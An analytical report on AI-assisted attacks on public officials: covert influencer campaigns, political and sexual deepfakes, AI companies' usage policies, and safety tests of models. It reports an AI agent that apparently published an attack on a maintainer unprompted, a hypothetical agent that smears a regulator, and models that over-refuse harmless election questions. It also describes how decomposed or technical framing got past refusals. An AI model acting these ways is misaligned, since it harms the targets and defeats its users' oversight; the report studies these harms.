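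Other campaigns used real people. In January 2026, many right-wing influencers began posting similar criticisms of a bill by Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, that would have Congress review exports of advanced AI chips much as it reviews arms sales. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* notes that the posts began the day after Trump approved the sale of one of Nvidia's powerful chips to China. The posts seemed to follow a shared script, but that doesn't show an AI model wrote it.

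Philip Dowdell's later investigation for Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, identified over 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote articles about AI. Their links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays for each click or sign-up. Dowdell found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, most of which supported the industry or the Trump administration's AI policy. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI.

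AI had a role in at least some of this. One of the promoted sites, Lyceum, launched in June 2026. In its first two months, every policy editorial it published without a byline was part of an Urban Legend campaign, and its other editorials appeared to be largely AI-generated. Influencers can bring such sites the readers that Acutus lacked. Lyceum did not answer Dowdell's questions, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

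The influencer campaigns are also some evidence that the industry was not running a single coordinated operation. Many of them attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which is hard to explain if OpenAI's allies were paying for everything. Some promoted the work of an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a rival group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. The group does not have to disclose its donors either.

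### Accusations against the other side

In November 2025 Sacks made a similar accusation about critics of AI, blaming public hostility to the technology on a $1 billion plot by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Donors do fund AI-safety groups, as they fund most advocacy. Neither that funding nor Brockman's donation is by itself evidence of covert attacks on officials.

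The evidence is better for covert foreign activity against the industry. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese bot farm whose posts blamed AI for straining the electricity grid and raising utility bills. Some included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers in June for a briefing on foreign propaganda of this kind.

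OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers accounts that joined the same debate. A likely fake account on X posted an AI-edited picture of a data center, and the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. These campaigns attacked an industry rather than named officials. Redirecting them at a county commissioner who had voted to approve a data center would take little extra work.

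Domestic groups that favor regulation also pressure individual legislators. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI safety laws. The same day, the Tech Oversight Project published a poll of voters in their districts, in which majorities said they would be less willing to support a candidate who endorsed such proposals. The poll was clearly meant as a warning to both members, but the group published it under its own name, so they knew who was attacking them and why.

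## Synthetic video and sexual images of officeholders

The ads against Alex Bores accused him of helping immigration agents. By the fall of 2026, many campaigns could also make a video in which the target appears to confess.

### From a line of attack to a video

Suppose an opponent wants to attack Marta Quill over her power company shares and her vote on rates. The opponent could have a narrator read the accusation over a photograph, or make a deepfake in which Quill appears to say it herself. For the deepfake, the opponent writes a first-person script, either quoting something Quill really said or inventing words for her. A speech model reads the script in a copy of her voice, which it can make from a short recording, and a video model animates a picture of her so that her lips match the sound. Legislatures provide both when they record hearings and publish portraits. Finally, an editor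 decides whether to label the video as AI-made, and how visibly.

Putting the accusation in the first person makes it stronger. Viewers can doubt an opponent who says that Quill voted for money, but a video of Quill saying it looks like an admission. Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, used this method against the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that an AI-generated Shapiro said he had fast-tracked data centers "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions". Whatever the facts about the donations and the data centers, Garrity's script had Shapiro connect them. The script also turned the disclosure into a joke by having the fake Shapiro thank "big, beautiful data centers" for making the ad possible. A spokesperson for Shapiro called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

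### What campaigns spent in 2026

Through October 11, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them. The group found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

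| Wesleyan count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | – | – |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| Through October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | Over 70% |

The Republican shares include outside groups as well as candidates. Democratic sponsors accounted for 18% of the ads in May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and 11% in September. After the election, Deck (2026) cited Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reporting total spending of $187 million and attributing 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

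For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project researchers found political ads that used AI by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and monitoring their own collection for deepfakes and other AI visuals. They also used reports from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising and supplied the spending estimates. When a member of the coding staff suspected that an ad used AI, the team had to confirm it before listing the ad.

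The group calls its total an undercount because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI. For example, a campaign that used AI to generate footage of a handshake instead of buying stock footage would probably go unnoticed. The reported share of ads without a disclaimer is likely too low as well, since disclaimers help the researchers find ads. The list also leans toward ads strange enough to make the news, which could exaggerate the gap between the parties if Democrats used AI less conspicuously.

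Even so, most of the gap is probably real. Republicans had more money, but not enough to explain it. In the two weeks to October 11, Republican Senate candidates benefited from $267 million in advertising and Democratic ones from $196 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans therefore had 58% of the total, but 88% of the spending on AI-made ads. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to AI-made ads because their leaders promote the technology. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's routine use of AI images is "a really normalizing force".

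The $137 million covers several months and every kind of race, yet it is less than a third of what both sides spent on Senate advertising in those two weeks. Not all of it paid for deepfakes of officeholders. One AI-made ad attacking New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to leave children cash, which could hardly deceive anyone about what Hochul had said or done.

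### James Talarico's old posts

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video of James Talarico, a Texas state representative and the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. For most of the 85-second video, Talarico appears to stand in front of a Texas flag and read his old social media posts aloud. He wrote the posts but never recorded himself reading them.

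The script adds remarks between the posts. After one that calls radicalized white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country, a voice whispers "white men" and the fake Talarico says "So true. So true", according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). In the NRSC's own published transcript, the fake Talarico says "Oh and best for last!" before a post about attending a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 as a teenager. Another voice describes the whole thing as a "dramatic reading", but only at the end.

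These short additions change what the posts reveal about Talarico, though a viewer who noticed them might think them harmless. A politician may regret an old post or have changed position since, but the committee invented a Talarico who is delighted with every word and still agrees with it. Showing the posts on screen with a narrator would have given voters the same true information without the invented enthusiasm.

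The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* describes how the posts appeared on screen, covering the fake Talarico's mouth as he read them. This let viewers read the original wording, but it may also have hidden any flaws in the lip movements. The video was labeled "AI GENERATED" on screen, though critics quoted in IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* considered the label easy to miss.

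The NRSC had already turned other Democrats' online quotes into video. It presented the Talarico video as a way to publicize what it called his "extreme statements", according to Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). That is a fair defense of quoting his posts, which is ordinary opposition research, but it does not justify the line "So true".

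Talarico's Republican opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, later ran a campaign ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue about God and gender that was invented rather than taken from the posts. Talarico responded that he had tried in the legislature to ban deepfakes from political campaigns "because they are misleading".

### Jon Ossoff's portrait

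In November 2025, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, voted against ending a government shutdown. The Senate campaign of Representative Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, then made a deepfake of Ossoff by animating his official Senate portrait. AJC's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) reports that the video begins, "Hi. It's Sen. Jon Ossoff. I just voted to keep the government shut down."

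The vote was real, and the first sentence of the fake speech describes it roughly as a critic would. The rest of the speech makes Ossoff seem to despise farmers, which no document could show. *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) reports that the fake Ossoff admits the vote will hurt farmers but says "I wouldn't know". *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* reports that he also remarks that people who depend on federal food aid are not at his fundraisers in New York or California.

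Collins's campaign included a small on-screen notice that AI had generated the video, according to a CBS report cited in Hoodline's *Peach State Voters Turn on Rogue AI as Deepfake Campaigns Heat Up* (2026). The notice did not work for everyone, as AJC's columnist first heard about the clip from a friend who was astonished that Ossoff would say such things. When the newspaper asked Georgia's leading Senate campaigns to promise not to use deepfakes of this kind, Ossoff agreed but Collins did not, according to the headline of AJC's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). The Collins campaign's post defended the video's message rather than the use of AI, claiming that Ossoff could not refuse the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer or "far-left donors".

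In 2026 the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of ads that used AI-generated scenes to show Ossoff receiving beauty treatments. The ads again drew on something reported, his campaign's spending on hair and makeup. They did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law does not require them to. Ossoff told C-SPAN that deepfakes in political advertising were "deeply troubling" and that the ad should come down at once. Solender's article includes no defense from the super PAC.

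The complaint did Ossoff little good. By mid-September a new ad was mocking his vanity, according to *He Feels Pretty! Jon Ossoff Wanted Ad About His 'Makeup Budget' GONE* (Sam J., 2026), a gleeful post on the conservative site Twitchy. Objecting to such an ad gives partisan sites a second story about makeup, but ignoring it leaves the ad unanswered. Ridout expects candidates in general to spend time correcting false material when they could be explaining their own plans.

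### Whether labels help

Campaigns that label their AI ads use anything from small print to a spoken announcement. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the many missing labels to a patchwork of state laws. One of the clearest disclosures came in an ad by the super PAC Front Line Action attacking Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. Text and a voice told viewers that AI had created the ad "in whole or in part". The ad includes an invented family photograph and a scene in which El-Sayed plays a board game whose cards carry extremist slogans. The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and people connected with him.

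Even that disclosure tells viewers how the ad was made but not which parts are untrue. "In whole or in part" applies equally to a real quotation and an invented photograph. The "AI GENERATED" label on the Talarico video has the same weakness. A skeptical viewer might wrongly conclude that Talarico never wrote the posts, while a trusting one might think the label refers only to the pictures and believe he said "So true". A notice that he wrote the posts but not the comments between them would be more useful, though a campaign has no reason to volunteer it.

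A label can also keep viewers from mistaking a synthetic video for real footage without protecting the target's reputation. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may recognize an ad as AI-made and still absorb the misinformation in it. This is an expert's judgment, not an experimental result. It is plausible, though, because people can remember a vivid scene longer than the small print beneath it, and because advertisers have long used actors and cartoons that viewers don't mistake for real footage.

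An experiment would have to measure the two effects separately. Researchers could show the Talarico video to one group with a prominent label and to another without it, and give a third group only the text of his posts. They would then ask everyone whether the footage was real and what they thought of Talarico. If people who saw the label knew the footage was fake but thought as poorly of him as the unlabeled group did, the label would have informed them without undoing the damage. The third group is needed because some of that damage would come from things he really wrote. The Wesleyan figures can't replace this test because they cover only what sponsors spent and disclosed, not how viewers responded.

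Ridout also worries that voters will respond by believing nothing. That would hurt honest officials most when they have a genuine recording to show and least when the ad is false, since voters would doubt both. It would also help officials caught doing something wrong in a genuine recording.

### Sexual deepfakes

Labels and corrections are nearly useless against sexual deepfakes, which make no claim about a vote or a donation. People often post them on websites devoted to deepfakes, where visitors know the images are fake, but the images still humiliate their target. Sexual deepfakes are therefore better understood as harassment than as misleading ads, and their makers may have no political aim.

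The American Sunlight Project, a research group, released the first systematic count of deepfake pornography targeting members of Congress in December 2024. Its researchers used a custom search engine to search 11 deepfake websites for current members, according to *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Women in Congress, Exposing Digital Harassment Crisis*. The group's announcement, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, reported over 35,000 instances involving 26 members. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, nearly one in six of the women in Congress. The AI Incident Database, which catalogs harms involving AI, describes the 35,000 as "mentions", so the number of separate images may be smaller.

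The study reported that women were 70 times more likely than men to be targets. That ratio depends on a single man, so finding a second would have cut it roughly in half, though the gap would still have been very large. The researchers also warned that their data captured only early November 2024 and that such material constantly appears and disappears.

Paris Hilton, a media personality who campaigns against such images, gave a much higher figure on November 17, 2026, when she spoke at the Capitol in support of a stalled bill that would let victims sue. She said her team had counted 156 women in Congress and that "83 have sexual deepfakes online right now", according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (OpDeathEaters, 2026). Her team prepared this figure, equivalent to 53%, for her meetings with lawmakers and does not appear to have published its method.

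OpDeathEaters, writing for an activist outlet, presents this as more than a tripling since 2024. The number of targets may well have tripled, since the tools have become better and easier to use. But a team that searched more websites, or the whole web, would have found more women even if the number of targets had stayed the same. Hilton's figure covers only women, so it can't be used to measure the gap between the sexes.

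Early results from an international study support the 2024 finding on that point. The researcher, writing for the European Digital Media Observatory, searched two dozen websites that host deepfakes for legislators' names and found dozens of legislators. Gender was by far the strongest predictor of who appeared, while age and seniority predicted little. Legislators in countries with explicit laws against such images appeared less often. The laws may deter people, but those countries could also differ in other ways.

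Name searches of this kind find images that someone has labeled with a politician's name, but miss those that circulate in private chats or without a caption. They are also more likely to find images of national figures than a single picture of a county commissioner that a former classmate made and sent to the neighbors.

There is less evidence about how the fakes affect politicians' work than about how common they are. Wesolowski and Ali (2026) report in *Fact check* that sexualized fakes are harming female politicians' confidence and reputations around the world and discouraging women from political life. Their examples include Kamala Harris and Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, spoke publicly about the problem in May 2026 after a fake of her went viral. Most targets have good reason to say nothing, because a public complaint can send more people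 looking for the image. Their silence makes it hard to know how many have turned down an interview, avoided a subject or decided not to run again.

The more detailed accounts come from people outside politics. Victims have told members of Congress about fear, lost work and months spent trying to get images removed. Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, needed eight and a half months to get fake images of her off Snapchat. The Fulcrum cites research in which 41% of women aged 18 to 29 said they censored themselves online, but that research covered young women in general, and legislators may be tougher or more used to abuse.

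Unlike Berry, a legislator has staff, a press office and lawyers, which make removal faster. But the office still has to find the images before it can ask a website to take them down, so an aide may have to search for fake pornography of their own boss.

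## AI companies' rules on public figures and what models do

AI companies can intervene when a user asks for a dossier, an article or a fake image, while an official's staff can ask a website to take down a fake image only after someone has posted it. OpenAI and Anthropic revised their usage policies in the fall of 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from using the company's models for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and for political campaigning or lobbying. Customers also may not profile people by collecting their private or sensitive information without permission, or use a person's realistic image or voice without consent in a way that could pass for real.

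OpenAI's ban on campaigning does not cover all opposition research, because the company defines the term narrowly. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an undated OpenAI help page, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may still have ChatGPT summarize public records for internal use, prepare memos, or help with a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to mass-produce posts and ads, or to write messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one. They also may not build campaign chatbots that talk to voters or the media. A public research agent like American Bridge's would be hard to reconcile with that last rule if it ran on an OpenAI model.

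OpenAI's help page explains campaigning but does not define lobbying, which matters for regulators because they don't run for office. If a trade association had ChatGPT write fifty articles attacking the official in charge of a pesticide rule, it would not be opposing a candidate. The articles would presumably count as lobbying, but OpenAI does not specify what that term covers.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such documents. Users may not build a file on someone, or gather that person's details from several places, to harass, intimidate, surveil or otherwise harm them. Anthropic also forbids fake personas, hidden sponsors, and mass automated messages to public officials that conceal their artificial origin. Another rule covers networks of websites that pose as independent sources to influence chatbots'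 answers, a possible purpose of Acutus.

In June 2024 Anthropic barred users from promoting any candidate, party or issue, and from lobbying legislators or regulators. In August 2025 it replaced these bans with narrower restrictions on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter targeting. A citizens' group can now use Claude to lobby a legislative committee openly, but OpenAI forbids the group to lobby with ChatGPT.

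| | OpenAI, November 20, 2026 | Anthropic, November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Bans threats, intimidation and harassment | Bans humiliating, bullying or harassing people, and organizing others to do it |
| Defamation | Bans it by name | Bans deceptive or misleading information about a person |
| Profiling | Bans profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorization | Bans dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm |
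| Tracking | Bans monitoring private or sensitive information without authorization | Bans monitoring someone's movements, online activity or associations without consent |
| Campaigning | Bans messaging at scale; allows internal research | No general ban; bans deceptive campaigns |
| Lobbying | Bans it | No general ban; bans hiding the sponsor |
| Images and voices | Bans realistic likenesses that could confuse viewers, unless the person consents | Bans fake statements by candidates or officials, and synthetic media of them without disclosure |
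| Sexual images | Bans them without consent | Bans them without consent |

Neither company sets a separate standard for criticizing public figures, so a senator gets the same protection from harassment as a private citizen. Some of Anthropic's wording would cover normal politics if its staff applied it literally. Good satire, for example, often humiliates someone. The rule against hiding a sponsor would have covered the anonymous memo that Barack Obama's campaign gave to reporters in 2007. The rule against monitoring people's online activity would cover Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer built largely with Claude to log House members' posts. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the journalism serves a forbidden purpose, but that exemption would not apply to a party leader's office.

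#### The Model Spec

Usage policies tell customers what they may do. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 29, 2026 version organizes this guidance around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He reports that the absolute prohibitions did not change, but that OpenAI now describes the highest-level rules, which users and developers cannot override, more in terms of not exposing private personal information or breaking the law, and less in terms of preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad change. A rule about private information gives a model no reason to withhold Quill's votes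 and financial disclosures, which are public, but it might give a reason to withhold her address.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Four requests about Marta Quill

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users ask a chatbot to summarize a legislator's voting record. But a campaign that asks ChatGPT to turn the summary into hundreds of posts against the legislator breaks OpenAI's rule on messaging at scale, even if every post is accurate. Anthropic has no comparable ban on accurate campaign material.

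#### A list of weaknesses for a rival

The second user works for Quill's opponent and wants a list of her weaknesses. A good answer would include the power company shares and the rate vote. OpenAI allows campaigns to summarize public records for an internal memo, so the request seems to be within its rules. Anthropic's dossier rule is less clear. It covers files compiled to "cause harm to the target", and the opponent wants to hurt Quill's chances. But Anthropic gives doxxing as its example, and counting a lost election as harm would ban all opposition research. Anthropic probably does not intend that, since it treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its own tests.

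A model can't tell who is asking. A reporter preparing for an interview, an undecided voter, Quill's debate coach and a man who plans to harass her could all type the same sentence. Asking users for a reason would annoy the honest ones and hardly delay a liar. A harasser's purpose may become clear later, for instance when he asks for fifty angry posts in different voices or the names of her children, but by then he has the list and can take it to another service.

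A model can control what goes into the list. It can stick to Quill's conduct in office, link each claim to a document, and include her explanation for the vote. It can say that she held the shares when she voted, without claiming that the company bought her vote. This list would help the reporter and the opponent, but would give the harasser little that he couldn't find in a newspaper. Leaving out her family would usually be sensible too, but voters would want to know if her husband ran the power company.

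This approach is better than guessing at motives, but it does not solve the problem. Someone can still break a hostile profile into small tasks that look like office work, as IcebergExplorer did. A user can also turn the finished list into attack content by removing the context.

#### A fabricated scandal

Both companies clearly forbid the third request, for a false story that Quill took bribes. OpenAI bans defamation, and Anthropic bans deceptive information about a person. A model can easily recognize the violation if the user admits the story is false.

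A user who wants a false bribery accusation written up might ask for an article about "the bribery case", as though it were an established fact. A reporter covering a real case might make the same request, so the model has to find out whether there was a case. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. A model with web search can look for charges or credible news reports and decline to write the article if it finds none. The search results could still mislead it if someone has already planted the accusation on a few websites.

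Fiction and satire are also difficult cases, because a novelist may want to write about a corrupt senator and a comedian may want to write a ridiculous confession for a real one. Anthropic's ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. An invented news report with no sign that it is a joke would not be exempt.

#### A home address and a daily routine

The last user wants to know where Quill lives, when she leaves for work and which route she takes. Anthropic forbids tracking a person's movements without consent, and OpenAI forbids profiling people's private information without authorization. A model should refuse even though the property deed is public, because a stranger with all three details would know when and where to find her.

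People can have honest reasons to ask about an official's home. A voter may suspect that Quill lives outside her district, which could make her ineligible for the seat. The voter only needs to know whether her house is inside the boundary, and a model can answer that without giving her address or any details of her morning routine.

Models do not always follow their developers' privacy rules. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a journalist found that the chatbot would disclose both, although they were out of date. The article also notes that every American city once distributed a phone book listing almost everyone's address and number. Ideas of privacy have changed a lot since then, and a rule that protects "private" information leaves the model to determine what now counts as private.

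### What models did in tests

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own statements about how models should behave. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%, as judged by the developers' own models. The test covered behavior in general, so it does not measure how often models break rules about officials.

#### False claims about 50 British MPs

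The most detailed test with real legislators, DisElect, is now two years old. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London gave 13 models 2,200 prompts that someone running a disinformation campaign might use (*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 2024). Half the prompts concerned false voting information, such as a wrong date. The other half mostly asked for material about 50 members of Parliament, including 20 from Labour and 20 from the Conservatives, with equal numbers of men and women.

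The prompts followed the stages of a simple campaign. A model had to write the opening of a news article about an MP, invent biographies for social media accounts, complain about the news from a left-wing or right-wing point of view, and then write replies agreeing with the complaint. Three of the four invented stories were accusations of misconduct against the MP, and in the fourth the MP had approved a nuclear power station.

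Most models complied with most prompts. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half of the test. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for the prompts about MPs and 6.8% for those about voting. Some models also wrote something more neutral than the prompt requested, which the researchers called a soft refusal.

The low refusal rate is partly a result of the test's design. Of the 1,100 prompts in the MP half, 100 asked only for an account biography and 250 concerned the power station, so about a third contained no accusation of misconduct and gave the models little reason to refuse. But even if every refusal came from the other 750 prompts, the models would have refused only about 18% of the accusations. The models also had no way to check whether an MP was under investigation, so compliance does not mean that a model had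 identified the story as false.

The three models that refused most often were all much more likely to refuse to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the target was a woman rather than a man, and when the target was a Labour MP rather than a Conservative. On average, they refused most often for Labour women and least often for Conservative men.

A Conservative could fairly object to both results, since the models spoke for the right less readily and invented scandals about its politicians more readily. The researchers did not establish why. Training might have made the models more cautious about attacks on women, or about language they associated with the right, without anyone intending a political preference. The sample was also small, at just ten women from each of the two main parties.

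Models that refused malicious prompts also tended to refuse some of 50 harmless questions about elections. Llama 2 and Gemma, for example, refused harmless questions, but the newer Llama 3 did not. A model with a high refusal rate may therefore be reacting to the subject of elections rather than to malicious content.

In the other part of the study, 2,340 people tried to tell the models' campaign material from material written by humans. Material from nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time, and Llama 3's did so most often, at 62%. The test did not measure whether anyone believed the accusations.

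#### Harassment and defamation in 2026

*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 newer models, including 3,994 examples of harassment, defamation and impersonation. The researchers gave the models what looked like legitimate technical work, without asking for abuse outright or using adversarial prompts, and the models produced harmful material to complete it. The same weakness helped IcebergExplorer get past refusals.

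Every model produced harmful content in all 15 of the study's categories, but they produced different kinds of harassment. DeepSeek wrote step-by-step instructions, Grok used openly hostile symbols, and Kimi invented realistic personal details to make a threatening story more convincing. Kimi's invented details could be the hardest for an official to deal with, because a false story with a plausible street and workplace might persuade a reporter to start asking questions. A hostile symbol is easier to recognize as abuse.

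*HarmProfile* collects harmful answers rather than counting refusals, so it does not show how often a model would refuse a request to smear Quill. It tests most of its 23 models on only one type of harm in each category, so many may never have been given a defamation task. The models' overall harmfulness scores range from 0.40 to 0.70 on a scale from zero to one. Half of each score depends on comparisons with other models, so 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were dangerous.

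Ma and colleagues conclude that harmfulness grows with a model's general ability, but their statistics support this only weakly. The correlation was 0.35, and with so few models it could easily have arisen by chance. They have better evidence that more capable models produce a wider variety of harmful material (a correlation of 0.55). That variety would help a smear campaign make its complaints look independent.

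Anthropic got much more reassuring results when it tested its own models with direct requests. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test using 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

Scores were lower in longer conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. Real operators also work gradually and can start again after a refusal, so these figures are probably a better guide to what a determined user could get. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions to its public products, which should lower the risk somewhat.

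#### Even-handedness between parties

Anthropic also measures whether Claude treats political viewpoints equally. It gives the model prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and checks whether the answers are equally thorough and thoughtful. A model that wrote three paragraphs defending one position and a single sentence defending the other would score badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic designed the test and graded its own models, but it has published the method and the prompts so others can repeat the test. It is also working with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a wider review of how its models handle political conversations.

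A model could do well on this test and still be unfair to individual politicians. It might explain conservative and progressive tax policy equally well, but write a longer list of weaknesses for a Republican senator than for a Democratic one. DisElect came closer to measuring that kind of bias because it used the same accusations against MPs of different parties. A similar test of current models would have to pair legislators with comparable records, since a politician with three ethics cases ought to get a longer list than one with none.

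### Refusals, monitoring and bans

Developers build some of their rules into the model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers remove forbidden material from the training text and then train the model to refuse certain requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Meta listed defamation among the harms it wanted to reduce this way in Llama 2.

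Other tools work while people use the model. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that look for signs of a violation, and it has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. It can warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. OpenAI also monitors use and can cut off access, though users may appeal.

Monitoring an account can reveal a pattern that a model might miss when it decides whether to refuse each request separately. A request to summarize one article about Quill is harmless, but forty requests from the same account about her relatives, her habits and the layout of her street are more worrying. Monitoring can also expose sensitive legitimate work. An investigative reporter might make forty requests about a corrupt senator and would not want a technology company to read them.

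Closing an account works best against people who have invested in it or don't know of an alternative. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the campaign went ahead, and its organizers had other models available.

The monitoring doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on someone's own computer, and the developer has no account to close. Nine of the 13 models in DisElect were open-weight, and the researchers ran several of them locally because a disinformation campaign might well do the same. Open-weight models are still trained to refuse some requests, and two of the three models that refused most often, Llama 2 and Gemma, were open-weight. But a user can keep rewording a request without anyone noticing, retrain the model to refuse less, or switch to one that rarely refuses.

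### Attacks that nobody requested

All these rules assume that a person is asking for the content, but attack content can also appear without such a request. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer, apparently without a human asking it to. Shambaugh was not an official, and a single case can't show how common such attacks are.

Officials could easily face something similar. A company might tell an agent to get a permit approved quickly. If a regulator delayed the application, the agent might look up the regulator's record and send a complaint to the ethics office or publish an article accusing the regulator of bias. The company might learn about it only when a reporter called.

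Anthropic holds people responsible for the agents they build or deploy. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to coordinate harassment across platforms, file abuse reports in bulk, or build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. OpenAI likewise bans harassment and defamation with ChatGPT's agent. These rules give the companies grounds to punish a careless owner after an agent breaks them, but they don't ensure that the owner supervises the agent.

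The model's own behavior therefore matters more when it works as an agent. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Model Spec instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, and not to get around a prohibition by delegating the work. An agent that followed both instructions would not publish an accusation on the assumption that the website was fake, or get another program to publish it.

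In April, Anthropic reported its first tests of whether its models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The researchers assigned these operations, so the results are little evidence about attacks a model might start without being told to.

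### The case for and against strict rules

Strict rules can protect powerful people from scrutiny. For example, a senator who has taken money from a power company would benefit if chatbots refused to list her weaknesses. Large newspapers and parties have researchers who could still find them. Small-town reporters, first-time candidates and voters with little time would lose the most. DisElect gives this concern some support, since the models that blocked malicious prompts also blocked harmless questions about elections.

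Loose rules make abuse easier. A stalker who would never have visited a county office might ask a chatbot for information, and a person with a grudge could send an ethics commission a hundred different complaints in a morning. Officials without a press office would suffer most. Some might decide that a seat on the county commission is not worth the trouble, which would also be bad for voters.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different requests. The public loses almost nothing when a model refuses to reveal Quill's daily routine, invent a bribe or run a hundred fake constituents. It loses a lot when a model refuses to connect her shares with her vote, and that refusal does little to stop a well-funded attacker, who can hire a researcher or download another model. Companies should therefore be strict about false claims, hidden identities and physical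 tracking, and relaxed about harsh but accurate criticism. Anthropic's current policy, as written, is fairly close to this, apart from a few phrases that its staff would have to interpret sensibly. OpenAI's is close on research but stricter on campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI says its limits on campaign uses give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

Accurate but misleading claims remain difficult to handle. The ad that tied Alex Bores to deportations relied partly on his real job at Palantir, and a model can't settle every dispute about what such a fact implies. It can at least include the target's reply, though a campaign would probably delete it.

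### When the official regulates the company

AI companies have a stake in what some of the officials their users ask about do in office. Suppose a legislator sponsors a bill that would make AI developers liable for defamation by their models. If a user then asks Claude or ChatGPT for her weaknesses, the answer comes from a model trained by a company that could lose money if her bill passed.

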